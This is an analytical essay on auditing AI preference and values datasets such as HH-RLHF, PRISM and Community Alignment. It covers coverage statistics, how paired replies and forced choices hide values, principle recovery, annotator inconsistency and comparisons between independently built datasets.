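The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, who published it in 1984, gives the number of different values. It also uses $f_2$, the number seen twice:

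$$S = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2} = 60 + \frac{12^2}{2 \times 6} = 72$$

The coders may have missed 12 values, a sixth of the estimated total of 72. Their coverage can still be 98.8% because the missing values would be rare, averaging about one report in a thousand each. The estimate of 72 is best understood as a minimum, and it is sensitive to small changes in the data. It would be 84 if only three values had appeared twice.

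Both methods assume that the reports are independent, but the rows of HH-RLHF are not. A value that came up in only one conversation would be counted four times if that conversation supplied four rows. With enough such repetition, no value would appear just once, and the estimated coverage would be 100% even if the dataset lacked some values. An auditor should therefore count each conversation once, and preferably each writer once.

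The results also depend on how finely the coders divide values. *Big Meaning* (2025) found that when codes are very detailed, researchers keep adding new ones as they read more documents, so a low estimate of coverage may only reflect a long list of near-synonyms. Broad categories have the opposite effect. Obi's coders had seven categories and used each at least 203 times, so both methods would show complete coverage, but only of those seven categories.

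Researchers have used the same kind of statistics outside ecology. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) cites a study of how many words Shakespeare knew. However, nobody seems to have published a Good–Turing or Chao1 estimate for a values dataset. The closest example may be *Health-disease processes among women agriculturalists in Central Amazon*, which plotted the number of themes found against the number of interviews to see whether more interviews would add many new themes. Interviewers often stop after a dozen or so interviews, when they hear few new themes. But according to *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, small samples recover only the most common themes.

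Good–Turing and Chao1 can describe only the source that researchers sampled, so an auditor needs to sample other people to find values outside it. With posts from a Reddit forum, they estimate which values would appear if someone read every post of that kind, but not the concerns of people who would never describe a family quarrel to strangers. For HH-RLHF, the estimate would apply mainly to text that roughly 20 prolific workers might eventually have typed.

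### Why equal shares are the wrong target

Obi and colleagues care more about the variety and quality of the examples in each category than about an even distribution. They accept that an uneven distribution may not harm a model's performance in every use, and they don't propose that the seven categories have equal shares of about 14% each.

An equal split would also depend on how the researchers divided values into categories. If they had made human rights and animal rights separate categories, there would be eight categories, and rights would get 25% of the data instead of 14% without being any more important.

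How often a subject comes up is a poor guide to its importance. Of the 110 articles that Obi and colleagues cite for their categories, 33 are about justice and rights and only seven are about information seeking, almost the reverse of the pattern in HH-RLHF. Philosophers tend to write about questions they disagree on, while people chatting with an assistant ask for things they want. Neither pattern shows how much a model needs to learn about each subject, so a blueprint's target weights should reflect how serious a subject is as well as how often it comes up.

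The number of examples a model needs also differs between values. A few hundred varied cases might be enough to teach it not to help with bribery, but dividing an inheritance fairly depends on many more details. The 2,980 pairs about justice in HH-RLHF might be enough if they included wages, privacy, discrimination and the treatment of animals. How much the two replies in a pair differ matters too. With one common training method, Bhatia and colleagues changed models' positions more with 9,453 pairs written to take opposite sides than with 60,908 pairs from HH-RLHF.

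Obi and colleagues suggest setting minimum standards according to a model's purpose, so that a medical assistant, for example, would have to reason well about medical ethics. A developer could require the assistant's training data to include a certain number of independently written conversations about consent, confidentiality and the fair use of scarce treatments. Adding more recipes to the dataset would lower the percentage of such conversations but not their number.

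## Whether comparisons and labels can carry a value

Most pairs in HH-RLHF gave workers little choice between values, and datasets with more varied annotators can have the same problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about taking time to heal. If both candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator still has to pick one, and later readers of the dataset can't tell what that person wanted.

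### Prompts, replies and labels

Movva and colleagues divide the making of a preference dataset into three stages. Somebody writes a prompt $p$, one or more models generate candidate replies $r_A$ and $r_B$, and an annotator adds a label $y$ for the better one. The probability of getting any particular example is

$$\Pr(p) \times \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p) \times \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

A value can be lost at any stage. If no prompt mentions a death, the dataset will have no comparisons about consoling the bereaved. A count of subjects like the one in *Value Imprint* can reveal this gap. If the subject comes up but every reply treats it the same way, annotators have nothing to choose between. Even when the replies differ, an annotator may choose carelessly, choose for an unrelated reason, or be outvoted.

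Similar replies are a problem because a reward model learns only from the difference between two scores. Suppose a reply's score is $wf + g$, where $f$ is how religious the reply is, $w$ is the weight that the reward model gives to this, and $g$ covers everything else. Then

$$r(A) - r(B) = w(f_A - f_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

If the two replies are equally religious, the first term is zero whatever the value of $w$. The labels then fit both a reward model that scores religious replies highly and one that scores them poorly, and adding annotators won't distinguish between the two.

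Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if the candidate replies differ on it, because a choice between them can then reveal a preference for or against it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which reply annotators chose. For example, emoji are a measurable preference in any dataset where one reply often has more of them than the other, but they are an expressed preference only if they affect how often annotators choose a reply.

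Chance alone won't produce much contrast between replies. If a model gives a religious reply one time in twenty, exactly one of two independent replies will be religious 9.5% of the time, and a set of four will include at least one 18.5% of the time.

### The answer that the Moral Machine left out

The same thing can happen when researchers write the options. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. Users had to pick one of two outcomes in each scenario. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour some kinds of person over others, including the young over the old and, more weakly, women over men.

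Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had produced some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions. Roughly half had to choose which of two groups to save, as in the Moral Machine, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the groups were men and women, 87.7% of those forced to choose saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the extra option chose equal treatment. The forced choice had measured a preference that almost nobody wanted a car to act on. Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment in which people must choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal racial bias, but they wouldn't show that anyone wanted cars to discriminate by race.

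In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same journal, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that their users couldn't state a preference for equality, but point out that users could act on one. Every scenario differed in at least two ways, so somebody who thought gender irrelevant could decide on other grounds. If millions of people had done that, gender would have had no effect on the results. This is a fair point about averages, but the average effect would also be zero if users disagreed about gender, with half wanting to save women and half men.

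They also object to the wording, because the first two options mentioned killing and the equal one didn't, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%. But on half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, and 53.1% of people now preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians over lawbreakers. Some of the drop may be due to differences between the participants, since the second study used an online convenience sample and the first used samples chosen to resemble the two populations.

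The best evidence in the reply comes from sliders that 585,531 Moral Machine users adjusted after making their decisions. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. It was the most common position for gender and fitness, which had mattered only weakly in the original results, and for social status, although the same users' decisions had favoured high-status people. For age, most users still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and the elderly treated equally. So the lack of an equal-treatment option had hidden a widespread view about status, and probably about gender, while people's view about age seems to depend on how researchers ask.

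When a user asks about abortion and both replies in a preference dataset take a side, an annotator who wants a balanced answer still has to choose one. The label then looks like a position on abortion. Adding a balanced reply, or letting annotators reject both, would avoid this.

### Comparing people with 21 models

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether models' ordinary replies vary enough to reveal people's values. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance.

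The researchers recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched each sample to its country on age, gender, education and region. They prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", of which 42 concerned the two dimensions. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose among four replies to each. Two replies took opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Then 21 models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fell to one side or the other of the balanced reply.

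In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of participants fell within the models' range, meaning they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions. This figure is not the share of answers that people liked. The models' scores were somewhat more varied in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

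The 41% also leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. Participants may have preferred the default because they shared its values, or because the other three replies were meant to illustrate a value and read less naturally. When the researchers included these choices, participants' scores shifted towards self-expression but remained evenly spread between traditional and secular.

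Some of that spread is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they divided evenly. Removing the default choices would leave about half of these, or three or four per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three non-default replies on four prompts would land in the top or bottom quarter of the scale 37% of the time. Scoring each person on two halves of the prompts and comparing the scores would show how much of the variation was real.

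The prompts may have hidden some differences between countries. Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from questions about matters such as God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ greatly. On Zhang's everyday prompts, the five countries looked much alike. People in different countries may want similar things from a chatbot, or prompts about travel and blog headlines may have revealed few of their differences. In either case, recruiting annotators from more countries won't make a dataset more varied if the prompts give them nothing to disagree about.

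### Asking for different values

Builders of preference datasets usually generate each candidate reply independently and rely on a setting called temperature to add randomness. Zhang's team generated sets of four replies to their everyday prompts this way and counted the sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values. On average across the models, 15% of sets had one, and 30% had at least one reply expressing survival values. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, because a model can vary its wording a great deal without varying the values it expresses.

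The researchers then had the same model write all four replies at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction named no particular values, so the models could already write traditional replies but didn't by default.

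This is a large gain for one sentence of instruction, though 40% of the sets still had no traditional reply. The standard for "traditional" was also lenient, because a reply qualified if the judge rated it more traditional than the balanced one. The judge matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, so a concern it doesn't associate with that word could be missing from every set, and a test on two dimensions chosen in advance wouldn't reveal the omission.

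To find out whether the extra variety mattered for training, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. Its 1,500 annotators held conversations with models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies. The first replies in each conversation came independently from 21 models. If a model can't learn a value from a dataset with so many people and models, uniform annotators or trivial subjects are unlikely to be the cause.

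The experiment kept PRISM's prompts and changed the candidate replies. One version used independent replies from a single Llama model, another used PRISM's original replies from the 21 models, and a third used replies that one Llama model wrote together after being told to make them diverse. GPT-4o, rather than the human annotators, picked the reply that best expressed a given value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained two Llama models on 5,463 prompts with three common fine-tuning methods and compared them with the versions without this training on 608 new prompts.

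With independent replies, the trained models expressed the target value more strongly than the originals about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Using 21 models instead of one made little difference. With the diverse replies, the trained models expressed the value more strongly around 70–90% of the time.

Training towards secular and self-expression values also worked better with the diverse replies, even though ordinary replies often express those values. When all four candidates are secular, choosing the most secular one gives the model very little to learn from. An audit that only counted how often replies expressed secular values would have rated the original dataset highly on them. Audits should count how often replies to the same prompt differ in the values they express.

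GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the models may have learned some of its biases along with the value. This was true of all three versions and probably doesn't explain the gap between them. Labels from a judge that always applies the same value are also much easier to learn from than labels from many people with mixed motives, so human labels would probably produce smaller gains.

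Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose among four replies, three written to be diverse and one default.

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
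| Typical number of comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |

For 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment, the annotators also explained their choice in writing.

### How to list the differences in a dataset

Zhang's test required the researchers to name two dimensions beforehand. Movva and colleagues developed a method that looks for differences without a predefined list. It turns each reply into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, then subtracts one embedding from the other. The result represents how the two replies differ, but in a form that people can't read.

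A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences using 32 features for the whole dataset and only about four for each pair. These limits force it to find differences that recur across many pairs. A feature has a positive value when reply A shows more of it, a negative value when reply B does, and zero when it isn't relevant.

To find out what a feature means, GPT-5 reads five pairs of replies in which the feature is especially strong and describes how the replies differ, for example that one gives direct advice and the other asks a question. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which reply in each better fits the description. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate with the feature's values. These steps use no labels, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to annotate it.

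The labels come in at the end, when a regression estimates how much each feature affects the choice:

$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the replies, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The researchers include length because annotators often favour longer answers, so a feature that is just more common in long answers would otherwise look important. The coefficient $\beta_j$ shows how well the feature predicts the choice between replies of equal length.

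The features seem to capture real reasons. The method never uses the written explanations in Community Alignment, yet 60% of those the researchers checked matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for a random set of inactive features.

### What PRISM and Community Alignment can measure

Annotators for both datasets were asked to start conversations about values, but the replies they could choose between differed. The table shows some of the features that Movva and colleagues found, and how much a reply's chance of winning changed when it had more of each feature.

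| Dataset | Feature of the reply | How often it occurs | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | gives substantive information about abortion | 4% | +11 |
| PRISM | asserts firm opinions instead of staying neutral | 23% | −8 |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial subject | 20% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | suggests practical steps over changes of mindset | 15% | +17 |
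| Community Alignment | is optimistic and leaves out criticism | 10% | +12 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |

PRISM mostly measures how people want a model to handle a sensitive subject, including its tone and whether it answers at all. Community Alignment reveals more about which considerations people want an answer to raise. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how each team generated replies, which fits the results of Zhang's training experiment. Movva's and Zhang's papers aren't fully independent, since Smitha Milli worked on both.

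The figure for sustainability shows how a fix for coverage can create a new problem. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with what the user had asked. The instruction to represent diverse values had apparently led the model to bring up the environment where it was irrelevant, and annotators rejected the replies for that reason. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centre or left. A reward model might instead learn that environmental advice is bad, and score it low even when somebody asks how to insulate a house. Builders who generate replies this way should check that each value is relevant to the prompt.

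Community Alignment contains something close to the choice that the bereaved user needed. One feature separates replies that offer cultural or spiritual reflections from those that give practical details. Annotators tended to reject the reflections (average coefficient −0.26, standard deviation between annotators 0.21), and their choices differed significantly with their politics. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, about 11% of annotators favoured the reflections. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn to score such replies lower for all users. Because the feature combines spirituality with a lack of practical detail, some annotators may have objected only to the missing advice and had no view about the spirituality.

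A value missing from the method's list may still be present in the data. With 32 features, the researchers found 24 distinct ones in Community Alignment, but with 128 they found 72. A difference that appears in one pair in a thousand is unlikely to get its own feature. The researchers also removed all non-English conversations, which make up two thirds of Community Alignment and might well contain different values. The descriptions of the features are only approximate. Across seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 features had a description that passed the check, and the average correlation between description and feature was only 0.33.

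The features achieved 77% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing in PRISM but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so much of what a model could learn from HH-RLHF's labels remains undescribed. The features are also only correlated with which reply wins. A reply may win because of something else that accompanies a listed feature, but a model could still learn the feature.

Sometimes an expressed preference is clear but undesirable. In votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the reply that beat the refusal often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, a reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2%, up from 8.9%, and its other scores did not fall.

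### Recovering principles from choices

An auditor might prefer a short list of principles to a table of features. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the procedure in *Constitutional AI*, where a model uses written principles to label pairs of replies. They start from the labels and look for the principles $c$ that best reproduce them:

$$\max_c \; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles}$$

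The original labels are $p_o$, and $p_M(c)$ are the labels that a language model $M$ gives when it follows the principles.

A language model first reads pairs of replies with their labels and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The language model applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for one reply or marking the principle as irrelevant. The researchers rank the principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keep the best.

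Findeis and colleagues tested the method on 130 human-labelled pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of preferences about how well models follow instructions. They used half the pairs to find principles and half to test them. The principles made little difference on the original labels, because GPT-4o already shared the annotators' preferences. The researchers then reversed all the labels, so that the worse reply counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them, so the principles must carry some information about the choices. But the first result gives auditors a reason to be wary of high agreement on ordinary labels, because a language model can achieve it with a useless list of principles by following its own preferences.

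By default, the method drops any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, so it discards rare values. Justice is probably the main subject of only 1% to 3% of HH-RLHF, so a principle about it would be dropped however well it explained the choices in those pairs. An auditor can lower the threshold or run the method separately on each cell of a blueprint. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the compression loses information and that different lists of principles may explain the same labels.

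Even a good list of principles is incomplete without a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Suppose the principles favour honesty, kindness and brevity, and one reply is honest while the other is kinder and shorter. If each principle counts as one vote, the second reply wins. Somebody who used the same list but put honesty first would choose the first reply.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how often the chosen reply depends on how a list of principles is applied. Findeis, a co-author, invented the method they criticise. They used six language models to recover principles from PRISM, AlpacaEval and LMArena data, then applied each list in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. In the other, the model voted separately on each principle and the majority won. The two procedures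 agreed on only 73.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Neither procedure was very accurate. The model reading the whole list reproduced 64.5% of people's choices, and majority voting reproduced 60.7%. When the researchers filtered out weak principles and rewrote vague ones, these figures rose to 65.5% and 64.6%, and agreement between the procedures rose to 78.4%. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared, which suggests that the model had been using its own judgment where the principles were vague.

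When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of replies, they disagreed roughly 27% of the time about which reply it favoured. Clifford and colleagues take this as evidence that the principles don't transfer well between models. However, the same model gave a different answer 19.5% of the time when it repeated the task, so most of the instability would remain even if everybody used one model. A developer who publishes recovered principles as a description of a dataset should name the model and the voting rule, and report how often the combination correctly predicts people's choices.

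### Labels that change when people answer again

Looking for the principles behind a choice assumes that the annotator had a reason for it. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this assumption by finding cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. PRISM had 683 such pairs of ratings, and 19.9% differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a model's standard greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

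The researchers then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had changed their score by 15 points or more for an identical reply. They judged that in 25 cases the material gave the annotator no basis for a preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have constructed an opinion on the spot. One of them scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to mistakes and one to a real but unsettled view.

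These numbers don't show how often PRISM's comparisons are wrong. Someone in a worse mood might give every reply a lower score and still rank them in the same order, and unstable ratings of greetings matter little in a dataset about values. PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, has more troubling results. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. In 281 comparisons of requests with the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time, though these comparisons came from only three pairs of requests.

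If such errors were random, they would weaken a preference without reversing it. When 90% of people prefer one reply but a fifth of annotators choose by tossing a coin, annotators still choose that reply 82% of the time. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Because of this bias, removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the average rating, which helps to explain why 18.6% of majority verdicts flipped.

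Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the usual methods weight unstable and stable judgments equally and so make the data more permissive. The scale may explain part of the pattern, though, because somebody who rated every request at 100 would never contradict themselves, while somebody who used the whole scale would have many chances to. A filter for consistency might therefore favour people who find everything harmful over people who make distinctions. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such a filter produces a better reward model, so for now developers should publish the verdicts with and without it.

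A developer who merges labels can lose a value even when the labels are perfectly stable. If 30% of people prefer the religious reply to the bereaved user, a majority of five random annotators will choose it only 16% of the time. Adding annotators makes the loss worse, and a majority of eleven will choose it only 8% of the time. Dropping the prompts on which people disagree doesn't help either, because, as *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues, those are the examples where values conflict.

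PRISM and HH-RLHF have one annotator per prompt, so researchers cannot tell a minority view from a careless click. Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts show how opinion divides, but telling real disagreement from inconsistent answers also requires asking some of the same people again. A developer could repeat a small share of the pairs a few weeks later with the replies in the opposite order. If three of ten annotators choose a religious reply both times, the dataset has recorded a value that a majority label would leave out.

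## Comparing independently built datasets to detect authors' priorities

Reviewers of a finished dataset react to choices its authors have already made. A second team could instead build a dataset from the same description of the domain, without seeing the first team's work. Categories that both teams include are more likely to come from the domain, while a category that only one team includes may come from that team's priorities.

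Fitzpatrick made a similar argument about tests in *The Meaning of Content Validity*: a test's definition should ideally be clear enough that a second test built from it would give the same people comparable scores, apart from random and sampling error. Training datasets have no scores, so an auditor has to compare their contents. If two datasets built from the same description differ greatly, the auditor should first suspect that the description was too vague, because two teams told only to cover "everyday ethics" will have to fill in the rest from their own experience.

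Suppose, for illustration, that each team has an 80% chance of including a category that belongs to the domain and a 20% chance of including one that doesn't. There is a 64% chance that two independent teams will both include a category that belongs, and a 4% chance that they will both include one that doesn't, so this agreement is 16 times as likely for a category that belongs. The chance that exactly one team includes a category is 32% in either case, so under these assumptions a difference between the teams is no evidence about whether the category belongs. If the second team copied the first team's list, the ratio would fall from 16 to 4, the same as for the first team's choice alone.

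### Seven scales for one illness

The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are. It divides the number of categories in both lists by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2016), the psychologist Eiko Fried used the index to compare seven common depression scales, which researchers often treat as interchangeable. Together, the scales covered 52 symptoms. The average overlap between two scales was 0.36, with pairs ranging from 0.26 to 0.61. All seven scales included 12% of the symptoms, while 40% appeared in only one scale.

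Each symptom appeared in three scales on average, so a typical scale had about 22 symptoms. Two scales of that length with an overlap index of 0.36 would share 11 or 12 symptoms, about half. The choice of scale still affects which patients researchers enrol, because Hamilton's scale concentrates on physical symptoms and Beck's on thoughts and feelings, according to Medical Xpress' *The heterogeneous nature of depression* (2016).

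Fried also reported the share of each scale's symptoms that appeared in no other scale, which ranged from 0% to 33%. The index alone doesn't show this, because a short list contained entirely in a long one can have a low index despite having no categories of its own. The depression scales weren't based on a shared description of the illness, so their differences reflect disagreement about what depression is as well as their authors' habits.

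### Applying the index to values datasets

To compare two values datasets, coders need one set of category definitions, preferably written by somebody outside both teams. The auditor should mix the examples and remove clues to their source, such as currencies and spelling, because coders who know which team wrote an example may see what they expect. Principles that combine several ideas, such as "be honest and kind", need to be split before coding.

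Suppose that teams in Chicago and Chennai each write 1,000 examples about the moral questions of caring for an ageing relative. The numbers and categories here are invented.

| | Chicago | Chennai |
|---|---|---|
| Categories found | 24 | 20 |
| Shared with the other team | 14 | 14 |
| Found only in this dataset | 10 (42%) | 6 (30%) |
| Examples of these | living wills, giving up driving, medical privacy | a daughter-in-law's duties, funeral rites, money sent from abroad |

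The two datasets share 14 of their 30 distinct categories, so the index is 0.47. The 16 unshared categories are more useful than the index, because the developer can ask why one team left each of them out.

The index depends on what counts as including a category. If the auditor required at least five examples, Chicago might have 20 categories and Chennai 17, with ten in common, and the index would fall to 0.37. It also depends on how finely the coders divide the domain. With five broad categories, nearly any two large datasets would score 1. The auditor should therefore set both rules before seeing the results. The index also ignores quantity, so two datasets could score 1 even if one devoted 90% of its examples to a single category. Porter's overlap measure would detect this imbalance because it compares each category's share of the examples.

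Some differences are due to chance. If a team writes about a subject once in every thousand examples on average, it has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 examples without mentioning it. A better experiment would have two teams in each city. Suppose teams in different cities had an average index of 0.47. The teams' backgrounds would explain much of the difference if the two Chicago teams had an index of 0.70 with each other, as did the two in Chennai, but not if teams in the same city also averaged 0.47. When only two datasets exist, the auditor can split each in half at random and compare the index between halves of the same dataset with the index between halves of different ones. This allows for chance and for coders' mistakes, but it can't separate the effect of a team's culture from the habits of its individual members.

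### A Japanese ETHICS

For *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) rebuilt ETHICS in Japanese instead of translating it. Japanese crowdworkers wrote 77,896 examples, and three or four others checked each one. Some describe wrongs that an American writer would be unlikely to think of, such as throwing a stone into an offering box, practising the flutter kick in a public bath, or being the only person singing a children's cartoon theme at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony.

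The Japanese team followed the ETHICS method and used the same five parts, so finding justice, duties and virtues in both datasets is not evidence that these are the right divisions of morality. ETHICS also leaves out mercy killing and capital punishment, and in its guidelines for everyday moral scenarios, the Japanese team told writers to avoid both, along with abortion. Both teams excluded the first two subjects because they were divisive, but an auditor who found them missing from datasets written on two continents might conclude that they matter little to ordinary people.

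Under the guidelines, writers also had to avoid words that give the answer away, including "steal" and "lie". A low count of thefts in the Japanese examples might therefore reflect this rule more than Japanese morality. The situations writers chose within each part are more independent than the parts themselves, so coders could learn more by comparing the situations.

Repeating a method with different people can still show where the method is weak. Agreement among the Japanese checkers was reasonable for most parts, with kappas between 0.59 and 0.78, but kappa was only 0.18 for judging which of two situations is happier. Takeshita and Rzepka point out that well-being is highly subjective. Two philosophers had also disputed many of the English labels in the same part. Disagreement in both languages suggests that the problem lies partly in the question itself.

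### What happens when datasets merge

Developers may combine several datasets in the hope of escaping one team's priorities. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged 421,662 items from ETHICS, Social Chemistry and UniMoral, which records people's reasons as well as their moral choices. Merging can fill a gap in one source with examples from another, but not a gap that all three share. Zeng and Mai acknowledge that their dataset inherits its sources' biases and is mostly in English.

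The sources also used different categories. ETHICS has labels based on ethical theories, while Social Chemistry has labels for the five moral foundations. Zeng and Mai trained two models to supply the missing labels, pairing each scenario with every category in the framework that its source lacked. This makes a count of categories almost meaningless as a test of coverage. A rule about running a blender at 5am would get labels for duty, virtue, justice and every other ethical category, even though it raises only one or two of these questions. Some of the added labels are also unreliable, since the model that rated scenarios on the moral foundations gave the right score on a five-point scale only 54% of the time.

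The merged dataset would probably overlap heavily with Delphi's training data, because both include ETHICS and Social Chemistry. Agreement between them would then largely reflect the same crowdworkers' judgments appearing in both. Before treating agreement as evidence, an auditor should trace each dataset back to the people who wrote the original scenarios.

Datasets built with the same language model may also share its gaps, as may be the case for ValuePrism and Ye's vocabulary of values. Teams could reduce this risk by using unrelated models or, better, by writing some examples themselves before consulting any model.

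### A public list of principles and a company's

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) has a design close to a comparison of two independent teams, although its result is a rough percentage and not a Jaccard index. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then compared the resulting rules with the principles Anthropic had written for Claude. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers also screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.

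Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered hateful or irrelevant, leaving 275. A program then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and the researchers ranked each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated share of each group $g$ that agreed with it:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

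This "group-aware consensus" penalises statements that one group dislikes. The researchers kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's list, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A rule that everybody in one group supported would therefore fail if only 70% of the other group agreed. The final list contains what both groups would accept, but it may leave out things that one of them cared about deeply.

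Huang, Siddarth and colleagues estimated that the two lists had roughly 50% of their concepts in common. The Jaccard index is 0.33 if this means that half the concepts in each list were also in the other, or 0.50 if it means that half of all the distinct concepts across both lists were shared. The researchers tagged the principles themselves after editing the public list, so they probably knew which list each one came from. They also made some close decisions, such as counting a public rule against sexual harassment as a match for a company rule against "harassing" replies.

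The public list was not fully independent either. The researchers supplied 21 statements at the start to show participants what a suitable rule looked like, and seven of them were directly inspired by Anthropic's principles. They argue that these made little difference among 275 statements. But Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) contains both lists, and some of their wording is suspiciously similar. Both include rules favouring the response that is "least threatening or aggressive" and opposing torture, slavery and cruelty, in that order. Another of the supplied statements, that the AI should be as helpful to the user as possible, is in the public list almost word for word. If the seven statements based on Anthropic's principles each contributed one shared idea, removing them from the public list would lower the index from 0.33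 to 0.28.

The differences are harder to explain as copying. The public list emphasizes balanced information more and includes adapting responses to people with disabilities, whom Anthropic's list doesn't mention specifically. But the public list has nothing like Anthropic's four principles about not offending people from other cultures. Each list therefore points to a plausible gap in the other. Neither mentions animals, an omission that comparing the two lists would not reveal.

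Huang, Siddarth and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their list of principles. The model trained on the public list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. The researchers didn't directly measure how well either model followed its principles, so they can't say which differences between the lists were responsible.

### Asking the public to rank replies

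OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than writing principles. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

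The 80% figure measures agreement with GPT-5 Thinking's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. The model might have agreed with most people even without a document, as GPT-4o did when researchers tried to recover principles from people's choices. Running the same model without the Spec, and again with another company's principles, would show how much of the agreement depends on the Spec.

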